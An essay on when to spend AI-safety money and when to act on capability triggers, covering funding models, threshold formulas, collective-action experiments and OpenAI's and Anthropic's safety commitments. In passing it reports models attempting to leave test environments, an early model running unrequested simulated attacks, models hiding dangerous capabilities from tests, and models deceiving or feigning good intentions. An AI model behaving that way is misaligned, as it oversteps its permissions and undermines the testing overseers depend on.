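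For waiting to be worthwhile, the choice between the plans also has to be hard to reverse. Suppose that the people hired for plan S could switch to plan L after a year and still achieve 85 if AI arrives late. Starting plan S immediately would then be worth 60 + 32.5*r*. This is more than the value of waiting, whatever the value of *r*, because the funder would get all the expected benefits of waiting while its staff worked in the meantime.

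### A model of money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) studies the same choice for the field as a whole. It considers a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides its money among research, influence and savings.

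Research includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence means control over how others develop AI, whether through personal contacts or government policy. Let *M*, *R* and *I* be the stocks of money, research and influence, and let *x* and *z* be yearly spending on research and influence in millions of dollars. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for the inputs, the stocks change each year at these rates:

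- money: *gM* − *x* − *z*
- research: *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- influence: *c* × *z*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Savings grow at a rate *g* that starts at 20% a year and falls toward 8.5%. The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns, so doubling spending on research adds only 23% to that year's new research, and doubling spending on influence adds 15%. Research goes out of date slowly, while influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, since other developers may overtake the ones a funder has won over. But a funder that already has influence finds it easier to get more, which the *I*^0.3 term represents.

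The factor *c* represents competition, which makes influence more expensive as others try to shape AI too. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2% as much.

The model then combines research and influence into a single number, *P*, for how prepared the world is. The two can partly replace each other, but a large stock of one does not fully make up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives at that moment, the probability of success is

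1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*P* − *P*₀)))

which gives an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation helps little when success is very unlikely or nearly certain, and most in between, around *P*₀. The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is.

Cook and Corlouer weight the probability of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives then. They discount later years by 2% a year, mainly because another catastrophe might come first. They use a computer program to search for the spending schedule that maximizes the total, which they call utility.

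### How fast to spend

The table shows the average share of capital that the best schedules spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much more utility these schedules produce than spending 4% every year, which Cook and Corlouer thought was somewhat more than funders were spending.

| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
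| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

The spending rates are approximate. For the two lowest rates, Cook and Corlouer give various values between 5% and 9%. They also put the gain in the central case at about 30% in one place but at 15% in their table.

The effect of difficulty comes from the S-shaped curve. If success is hard and AGI is likely to arrive by 2030, the funder has to spend quickly to get near the steep part of the curve. If success is hard but AGI is decades away, the funder can do better by saving until it has enough money to reach the steep part. For the same reason, a richer funder should spend a larger share of its money each year. Cook and Corlouer even found a case in which a funder who expects AGI around 2030 should save for the chance that it comes later. In that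 case, success is almost impossible at first, and research can largely replace influence.

In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain. In it, a funder that has to keep one spending rate does best at 4% to 6% a year. If the funder can change the rate once, in 2030, it should spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but for someone who doesn't know which cell of the table describes the real world, its rates are a better starting point than 35%.

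### Why a warning can raise early spending

The main results assume that AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a *fire alarm*, which gives the funder advance warning of exactly when AGI will arrive. If the warning comes six months ahead and the funder spends 10% of its remaining money in that time, utility is 36% higher than with no alarm. If it comes a year ahead and the funder spends 20%, utility is 56% higher.

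When a funder expects a warning, the best schedule spends more in the early years. Cook and Corlouer call this perhaps unexpected and do not explain it, but their assumptions about the alarm period suggest why. They expect money to buy little research in the last few months, because only a few people inside the leading laboratories will be able to do useful work. So doubling the research budget during the alarm adds only 3.5% to research output (2^0.05 ≈ 1.035). Doubling the stock of research beforehand adds 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), because those few people have more to build on. For influence, the figures are 7% and 23%. Early spending therefore raises output in the last months much more than a larger reserve does.

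The effect could reverse under other assumptions. In a later simulation, Cook assumed that money has the same returns after the alarm as before it, and he expected that removing the alarm would then raise the best rate of early spending. Whether a funder should save for a warning depends on what it could still buy in the last few months.

The 36% and 56% also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Because Cook and Corlouer use different powers before and during the alarm, the comparison between the two periods changes if they count money in dollars instead of millions of dollars. The switch multiplies *x*^0.3 by about 63 but spending to the power of 0.05 by only 2, so last-minute research looks much less productive although nothing real has changed. With a unit of $10 billion, most yearly budgets would be less than one, and the smaller power would give *more* output than the larger one.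 The table of spending rates isn't affected, because it assumes no alarm, but the size of the alarm's benefit is unreliable.

### One funder, forty inputs

The model has about 40 inputs for users to set. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his guesses, and sometimes only five. The program also can't guarantee that it has found the best schedule.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it doesn't properly count safety research the funder hasn't paid for. There could be a lot of that research by 2050, and if others will solve the problem anyway, it hardly matters when the funder spends.

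The assumption of a single funder matters more to anyone using the results. Suppose the best spending rate for the whole field is 12% of its money a year, but funders with 90% of the money spend only 4% of theirs. That comes to 3.6% of the field's money, so a funder with the other 10% would have to spend 84% of its own money in one year to make up the difference. If the others noticed, they might spend even less. Each funder therefore has to predict how the rest will respond, which is a game theory problem the model doesn't cover.

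Some of the model's inputs were soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, had $32.3 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of this, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks after they published. They assumed that AI safety's share was about $4 billion. Halving that amount in the model lowers utility from 0.317 to 0.219 and makes slower spending more attractive.

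More money may since have become available. In *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk from the non-profit funding platform Manifund, the speaker expected billions of dollars of Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety soon. In the model, ten times the original money would raise utility to 0.668 and favour much faster spending. But the model's funder has money that grows smoothly, whereas AI shares could fall sharply, and early employees may not be able to sell theirs yet.

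Cook and Corlouer's three medians were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote. Ord's median of 2038 is now 12 years away, between their short and middle cases, and Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is about four years away, closer than any of them. Both medians support spending faster than the central 12%. Laboratories and governments also pay for much more safety work than in 2022, so the model's omission of outside research matters more and its exact percentages are less useful.

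### What a better forecast is worth

A funder could also pay to improve its timelines before committing to a spending schedule. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate how much this would help. It compares a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039).

If success is of medium difficulty, a funder gains about 40% in utility when it goes from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one and changes its spending to match. The opposite change gains it about 20%. When Cook varied the difficulty, the gains were largest for funders who had been wrongly confident in short timelines when success was hard, because they had spent money early that they later needed.

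A funder gains little or nothing from adjusting its spending schedule when its confidence in the short forecast shifts by less than ten percentage points. Even a move from 40% to 60% makes very little difference, because the best schedules at those two levels are so similar.

This affects how to estimate *r* in the example of plans S and L. If a year of forecasting moves the chance of early arrival from 50% to 55%, plan S becomes slightly better than plan L, but the funder gains almost nothing by switching. Only evidence that shows one plan is clearly better should count as settling the question. People with firm opinions therefore have more to gain from checking their timelines than people who are already unsure, if the evidence could change their minds.

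Cook also found that correcting the field's spending rate would help about as much as the biggest improvements in timelines. He thought funders were spending less than even the medium forecast justified, so they could have rightly spent more without settling the question. He was less confident in these results than in the original ones.

### Simpler models, different rates

Dickens, a donor who writes about when to give, has built two much simpler models. In the earlier one, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI goes well if total research has passed some unknown amount by the time AGI arrives. The best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when the median arrival date is only ten years away. With a median around 2050, it peaks at about 3%.

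These rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's partly because the funder in Dickens's model also values money left over after AGI arrives, so it has a reason not to spend everything on safety. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money is worth nothing.

Dickens's newer model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), gives a much higher rate of giving. It addresses how fast he should give away money he had already set aside for charity. He assumes the money will be useless after the *singularity*, by which he means the point at which AI transforms everything. If he knew the date, he would give an equal amount each year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects and late ones benefit from better information.

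Since he doesn't know the date, he divides his money among the possible dates according to their probability. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or ten, he gives away half the money at 20% a year and the other half at 10% a year. Together, these come to 15% of the original sum each year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five if the singularity hasn't come. With a median of seven years, he would start by giving about 20%.

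The newer model spreads gifts evenly over time. It includes no investment returns and doesn't calculate whether early or late gifts do more good, so the increase from 5% to 20% doesn't show that the best rate has quadrupled. Spreading gifts evenly is a reasonable rule for someone who can't decide between the arguments for giving early and late, and the rate is easy to recalculate every year.

### Saving for an intelligence explosion

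Some people think the best time to spend will be much later, during an *intelligence explosion*, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that large donors should mostly invest until then. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft of his suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks it should be 30% to 50%. Over three and a half years, those totals average roughly 1.4% a year for MacAskill's figure and 9% to 14% for Manifund's.

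MacAskill expects investments in AI to grow very fast and money to buy more once AI systems can do all the work that people do now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a similar reason why money could be useful later. Finding and training good researchers takes time, but a funder could employ as many copies of a capable AI system as it could afford.

Manifund replies that many future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of the year's funding, or wait until the money has grown tenfold and give $10 billion when other donors are giving a trillion dollars a year. Waiting would reduce the donor's share of annual funding from 50% to about 1%, and its impact would fall by the same factor if impact is proportional to share.

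That example assumes an extreme figure for other people's giving and a harsh rule for how much it reduces the value of a gift. If we instead use Cook and Corlouer's assumption that research output rises with the 0.3 power of yearly spending, the $10 billion gift would add about a tenth as much as $1 billion would today, rather than a fiftieth. Waiting is better if other donors give less than about $34 billion a year, and giving now is better if they give more. This calculation leaves out the possibility that AI workers will make every dollar more productive, which would favour waiting, and the risk that AGI arrives before anyone spends the money, which would favour giving now.

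MacAskill and Manifund also disagree about whether money will still matter. Manifund worries that donors who wait for AI to spend their money well may find that humans have already lost most of their influence. Cook has since guessed that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence arrives, and that it therefore makes sense to give more aggressively.

Manifund's practical argument seems stronger than its arithmetic. New organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and donors learn to give well by giving. Manifund is a funding platform, so it has an interest in donors giving sooner, but the argument is consistent with Cook and Corlouer's assumption that earlier work makes later spending more effective. MacAskill accepts part of the argument, since he thinks some of the best gifts now are those that will let donors give more, and more effectively, later.

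### Short timelines first?

People who work on AI safety have to decide which timelines to plan for as well as how fast to spend. A common argument is that they should plan for short timelines first. If AI arrives late, they will still have time for the slower work, but if they start with the slower work and AI arrives early, it will be too late to prepare. Few others are preparing for an early arrival, and it is easier to guess what will be useful in two years than in twenty.

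This argument about option value depends on how much the slower work loses by starting late. The research group in the earlier example starts plan S and switches to plan L if it learns in time that AI will arrive late. Starting plan L immediately and sticking to it is worth 65, and the table shows how good the group's information has to be for starting with plan S to be better.

| What plan L pays after a late start | Average value of starting with plan S | Chance of learning in time needed |
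|---|---|---|
| 85 | 60 + 32.5*r* | 15% |
| 40 | 60 + 10*r* | 50% |
| 30 | 60 + 5*r* | Never better |

If plan L loses only 15 of its 100 points by starting late, doing the short-timeline work first is almost certainly right. If it loses 70, the group gains nothing by putting off the slower work.

Some work can start late. A detailed plan for controlling a 2035 system would probably be better if written in 2033, after seeing what the systems are like. But training people and building fields are hard to do quickly. Forethought says that the field around effective altruism has grown by between 10% and 25% a year. At 20%, a group grows about 6.2-fold in ten years. If it starts growing five years late, it has to grow by 44% a year to reach the same size by the same date, and new members would have far fewer experienced people to learn from.

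Forethought therefore rejects the idea that all work for long timelines can be "costlessly deferred". Its examples of slow work include building an AI safety community in China, reaching school and university students, and supporting junior politicians who may later hold senior office. It also accepts that some work for short timelines helps in the long run, because the researchers who do it can move on to other problems.

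Ord discussed similar questions in a 2014 essay on the timing of labour, published by the Global Priorities Project. He considered five effects:

- *Nearsightedness* means that people see less clearly what a distant problem will require, which favours working on the details later.
- *Course setting* means choosing a direction, which is cheaper before people have committed themselves to another one.
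- *Self-improvement* means gaining skills, and people who do this early can use them for longer.
- *Growth* means bringing in more people, who can then bring in others.
- *Serial depth* means the number of steps that have to follow one another, which extra staff can't shorten.

Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, which ended in 2024. A group that expects AGI in 15 years could still follow that advice, but one that expects it in three has little time left to benefit from growth. Distinguishing between these kinds of work is still useful because it lets a group ask which parts to do first, rather than whether to work now or later.

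Forethought compares three dates by which AI could fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that if AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Leaving aside which date is more likely, someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points.

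Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well meet that condition, since they can start immediately. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in two years. Forethought concludes that efforts to reduce takeover risk matter most if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years, with direct work best suited to the earlier part of that range and funding to the later part. For other work to improve the future, it favours timelines of more than ten years.

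Forethought published these rough estimates to get feedback. The 30% to 50% figure depends on judgements about politics and values that others could reasonably reject. The difference between people and money is easier to defend, because it comes from how quickly each can start being useful. An experienced evaluator who spends 2027 preparing for 2045 gives up work that few others could do that year. A large foundation that tried to spend everything in 2027 would soon run out of good projects.

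### When a reserve is preparation

A funder that holds back money for an emergency should be able to say what the money would buy and how quickly. In Cook and Corlouer's short-alarm scenario, a funder with $4 billion spends about $400 million of it in six months. Holding the other $3.6 billion doesn't help it prepare for that emergency. The funder may have other good reasons to keep that money, such as high investment returns or better projects next year, but it should judge those separately.

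Even the $400 million is only useful if the funder can spend it well. That requires staff who can make grants in days, organisations the funder already trusts and contracts it can sign quickly, all of which cost money beforehand. A foundation that has spent nothing on AI safety but plans to act decisively in a crisis is mostly delaying, because it would have to build relationships with grantees when everyone else was also looking for help.

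A funder that is waiting to learn more should be able to say what evidence it expects, when that evidence will arrive and which decision it could change. A foundation meets this standard if it postpones a large grant for three months to see the results of a pilot project, but not if it postpones the grant until timelines become clearer.

Some reserves, such as dormant emergency laws, cost very little to maintain, and unspent money can earn interest. But researchers can't recover time they don't use, so it rarely makes sense to keep them idle in order to stay flexible.

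Leaving two posts empty would do little to prepare the laboratory with ten posts for a sudden incident. If it takes four months to hire and train someone, an incident that lasts two weeks will be over long before the new person can help. The laboratory would do better to fill both posts now with people who can test models in ordinary weeks and join the on-call team during incidents. It should keep a post open only if it expects to learn something soon that would change whom it hires, such as whether its next model is better at hacking or at biology. If the test results are due in six weeks and the wrong specialist would stay for three years, waiting would leave the post empty for about 4% of that time and could well be worthwhile.

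## Triggers that turn indicators into action

A *trigger* is an observable condition on which an actor has agreed beforehand to act or reassess. Triggers connect the two kinds of preparation. A laboratory can track a measured trend, such as the length of the hacking tasks its models can complete, and start a plan it has already written when the trend crosses a set threshold. Its managers don't have to predict the date, but they need a rough idea of how fast the trend is rising, because the response takes time and the models keep improving in the meantime.

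### The parts of a trigger

In an *if-then commitment*, an AI developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could advise a would-be terrorist who has a college education but no specialist knowledge, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The commitment applies if the advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

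The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it can't do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

People with very different timelines can accept this commitment. Those who expect the capability next year also expect the safeguards soon, and those who think the capability will never arrive expect the developer to pay for little more than some tests.

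Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they produce a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions, and reason that a model that fails these could not guide a novice through making a weapon. A good score is harder to interpret, because a model that passes might still be unable to do so. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore proposes a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near.

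Dutch flood planners have a more developed method for deciding when a threshold is near enough to act on. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how it is used in the Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for climate change. Each flood defence works only up to a certain point. Lake IJsselmeer, for example, drains into the sea at low tide, so there are fewer chances to drain it as the sea rises. Planners estimate when the present arrangement will stop being good enough, then subtract the time they need to study, approve and build the next one, such as larger pumps. This gives the latest date for a decision, and the warning should come before that date.

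The programme's indicators, called *signposts*, differ in how early and how convincing they are. Global sea level reveals a change sooner than measurements on the Dutch coast because it is less noisy. Flood damage shows up later and has many causes, but officials find it more persuasive. The programme also tracks how often storm-surge barriers come close to closing, which happens more often than actual closures and will probably reveal a change earlier. An AI laboratory could similarly count its models' failed attempts to leave a test environment, without waiting for one to succeed.

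A usable trigger needs five parts. The last column gives a hypothetical version for the laboratory with ten posts.

| Part | What the planner must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure | Time horizon on hacking tasks |
| Threshold | Which value starts the response | 10 hours |
| Measurer | Who runs the test, and with what access | An outside evaluator who can test unreleased models |
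| Action | Who does what, and with what money | Two evaluators join the on-call team, and engineers start a project to protect the models from theft |
| Deadline | When the action must start and finish | Start within two weeks, finish within 12 months |

Planners can easily neglect to decide who will measure an indicator. The Delta Programme names a body to follow each signpost, and ten outside experts watch for signs that the plan needs to change. No equivalent body tracks some of the most important AI indicators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a piece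 of work may not be the same as substantially automating it. Even if the figure reaches 51%, people could reasonably disagree about whether the condition has been met.

### Where to put the threshold

If a response takes *L* months and the indicator doubles every *D* months, the indicator will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the response is ready. To finish in time, the planner has to start at

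threshold = danger level / 2^(*L*/*D*)

Suppose a laboratory thinks its security will be inadequate once a model can complete hacking projects that take a skilled person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Better security takes 12 months to build. The table shows the right threshold for starting that work under three doubling times. The last column shows how much warning a 16-hour threshold would give, which is the longest horizon METR thinks its current tasks can measure reliably.

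| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Threshold needed | Warning from a 16-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 51 hours | 24 months |
| 4 months | 8x | 21 hours | 13.5 months |
| 89 days | 17x | 10 hours | 10 months |

Only the 10-hour threshold is within the reliable range. At the two slower rates, the laboratory can still use a 16-hour threshold, but it will start its response earlier than necessary. With a four-month doubling time, the extra six weeks hardly matter. With a seven-month doubling time, the response would start almost a year too soon, which adds nearly $3 million if it includes an on-call team at $3 million a year. At the fastest rate, a 16-hour threshold would start the response about two months too late.

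A laboratory that accepts the 89-day rate may already be late to act. METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, above the 10-hour threshold, but the interval is wide enough that a manager reluctant to act could dispute whether the threshold has been crossed. The estimate also covers a broader set of software tasks, so hacking would need its own series of measurements and its own doubling time.

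The formula assumes continuous measurement. If the laboratory tests its models every three months, the indicator could cross the threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one, so the planner should add three months to *L*. With a four-month doubling time, this lowers the threshold from 21 hours to about 12.

Preparation has the opposite effect. If signing contracts and getting approvals beforehand cuts the laboratory's response time from 12 months to six, the threshold at the 89-day rate rises from 10 hours to 40. The laboratory can then wait for better evidence and is less likely to act unnecessarily. But it would need longer test tasks, because 40 hours is outside the reliable range.

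The planner may also be wrong about the danger level. If models become dangerous at 84 hours instead of 167, the response will be one doubling time late, which is three to seven months.

### False alarms and misses

Tests have errors too, and a planner can use a lower threshold to allow for them. Suppose a laboratory wants to catch every model with a true horizon of 21 hours or more, and that its measurements are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. This is slightly worse than METR's interval for Sol implies. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the laboratory faces these odds:

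| Typical error | Threshold | Chance of missing a 21-hour model | Chance of flagging a 10.5-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 21 hours | 50% | 16% |
| Factor of 2 | 6.7 hours | 5% | 74% |
| Factor of 1.4 | 12 hours | 5% | 36% |

If the threshold is 21 hours, half the models with a true capability of exactly 21 hours will score below it and be missed. Lowering the threshold to 6.7 hours catches nearly all of them, but also flags about three-quarters of models that are only half as capable. A more accurate test halves the false alarms without missing any more of the dangerous models. If a laboratory's response is expensive, improving the test could easily help more than further debate about the threshold.

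Mengesha points out that false alarms also do damage later, because people then trust the trigger less and press for looser standards. When a trigger misses a real problem, harm builds up unnoticed. He thinks the risk of getting the balance between these two errors wrong is one reason companies prefer informal procedures, which leave room for interpretation.

Acting in stages can reduce both errors. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish weak signals, which justify further study, from strong ones, which justify construction. When the Delta Programme's experts warned that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, the programme commissioned more research but did not yet speed up its building work. A laboratory could use the cheap test with the 6.7-hour threshold to decide which models need the more accurate one. If the errors in the two tests are independent, about 27% of the 10.5-hour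 models will fail both (0.74 × 0.36), but the chance of missing a 21-hour model will rise to roughly 10%.

But the errors may well not be independent. A model can seem harmless in every test and then show the dangerous capability when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. It can also seem dangerous because it has memorised answers to similar questions. Repeating the same kind of test won't correct either mistake, so the second test should use different tasks and preferably different people.

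### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A single laboratory can choose a cautious threshold and accept some false alarms. But when several actors have to hold back together, uncertainty about the danger level lets each one hope that its own small contribution to the risk won't be the one that matters.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 50 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. In some groups, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computer would pick it at random from a range centred on 150 after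 the students had decided how much to contribute. Before deciding, the students could propose a group target and make a non-binding pledge.

The theory predicts a sudden change in behaviour as the range widens. Suppose the group is on course to contribute enough to be completely safe. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have paid, and so gains €0.95. If the range is *W* chips wide, holding back the chip also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*, which costs €15/*W* on average. Contributing is worthwhile only if this average loss is at least €0.95, which means *W* can be no more than about 15.8. The theory therefore predicts that students will cooperate when the threshold is between 145 and 155, but not when it is between 140 and 160.

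| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that were not completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 treatment, where uncertainty was only slightly greater, every group failed. Among the groups with the widest range, one reduced its risk by seven percentage points and the rest did not reduce theirs at all. All the groups would have been better off contributing enough to be safe.

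Better information may not restore cooperation if it arrives after trust has gone. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Most groups initially knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of them unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Learning the $108 to $132 range improved cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, while learning the $84 to $156 range did not help enough.

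The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and they all had the same money and knew the odds. AI companies differ in size and disagree about the range in which the danger lies, which probably makes cooperation harder. But they also deal with one another for years and have reputations to protect, which could make it easier.

The experiments suggest that a trigger can be useful even if nobody knows the true danger level, because regulators can still draw a clear line and guarantee a penalty for crossing it. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, a student who holds back an expensive chip gains €0.95 but raises their expected loss by €0.15. A fine of just over €0.80 for each missing chip would therefore make contributing worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to enforce its limits, as a real example.

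An intermediate target may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game modestly raised their chance of reaching the final one. For AI companies, this favours a series of modest triggers over a single promise to stop just before catastrophe.

### How two companies' commitments held up

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities by level. Under the version in force in early 2024, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards, or further develop one that still rated Critical. OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, so the earlier version is not a fair test of what it did in 2026.

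OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card, the safety document published with the model, described this as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later.

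The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026), only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI's case for releasing a Critical model therefore depends on keeping its most dangerous uses away from most customers. OpenAI also plans to expand access and loosen some restrictions through its Daybreak programme.

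The trigger worked partly as it should, because OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof. A buffer exists to allow this. The precaution was reasonable. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with the hacking filters switched off, an early version of Astra carried out a simulated attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests show how much depends on the filters, but not how often the released version would do the same.

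Reaching the highest level did not stop OpenAI from selling the model, so its commitment has not been tested in the hardest case, where following it would mean giving up a major product while competitors carried on. OpenAI also went from High to Critical in about seven months. If the safeguards for a Critical model took a year to build, OpenAI would have had to start building them about five months before it rated any model High.

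Anthropic had made a more demanding commitment, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha's description of such promises as firm no longer fits Anthropic.

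Anthropic reasons that a company six months ahead of its rivals can pause for four months and still lead. If it is only one month ahead, the same pause leaves it three months behind, and a rival, possibly one with weaker safeguards, develops the dangerous capability anyway. The pause might then make the world less safe.

But the condition removes the promise in a close race, when people would most want it because companies are most tempted to skip safeguards. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any given time, and in a close race none would.

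The 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper anticipated Anthropic's policy change less than 18 months before it happened. It suggested "escape clauses" for companies whose less careful rivals were close to building more capable models, but expressed hope that nobody would need one soon. It also warned that voluntary promises would not keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run.

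Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but both cases are consistent with the idea that a company keeps a commitment while it gives up fairly little by doing so. Both companies will give up more at times, since they paused some work after incidents in the summer of 2026, but a trigger is meant to prompt action before something goes wrong.

A promise that depends on what rivals do could still be useful if the rivals made the same promise and someone could check that it was kept. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination on the pace of progress, but the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which would give up much less of its lead than a pause. Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans, which would at least let others see when a company weakens its commitment.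 A regulator could make the threshold binding on every company.

### Acting automatically or reassessing

Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators as automatic "trip wires". They note that AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. It is hard to predict which capability will matter, people argue about its importance when it appears, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to decide when to revisit a plan and to give people a common vocabulary for the discussion. For example, if an AI system could complete a several-week software project on its own, planners should reconsider any policy that assumes transformative AI is far away.

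*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that companies should act as if they had committed in 2020 to pause AI development if models began to deceive people or feign good intentions, because models have now done these things or come close.

No company made that promise, and someone who writes a condition afterwards can choose one that models have already met. Still, the post is right that reassessment has a weakness, because people who look at each new capability only after it arrives can get used to it and raise the threshold for action every time.

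The choice also depends on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues match three kinds to different evidence:

| Policy | What should prompt action | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists |
| Research and innovation | Nothing in particular, as support should be continuous | Training people and building computing infrastructure take years, and stopping and starting is expensive |
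| Jobs and education | Measured changes in employment, wages and productivity | Disruption will probably take years and leave time to respond |

The first row suits a trigger best, although a capability shown in a test does not always give attackers an advantage in practice. They may still lack materials, or defenders may benefit just as much. Sarma and colleagues want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

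The third row depends on disruption being gradual. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within a year, a government could wait for unemployment figures before spending most of its retraining money, but it would need the programme already in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may have to notice and correct as they go.

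Reassessment takes time, so the threshold for triggering it has to be lower. If a board takes two months to decide whether to start the 12-month security project, *L* in the threshold formula becomes 14, and with a four-month doubling time the threshold drops from 21 hours to about 15. A board that wants to keep its discretion should therefore accept earlier alerts and more false alarms. It will also be deciding when a new model is nearly ready and a delay would be most expensive, so it will have strong reasons to find the evidence unconvincing.

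An automatic trigger avoids the delay and much of the pressure, but it takes effect even if the test behind it is faulty. A company that must stop work as soon as it finds a dangerous capability also has less reason to search hard for one, which is another argument for having someone else do the testing.

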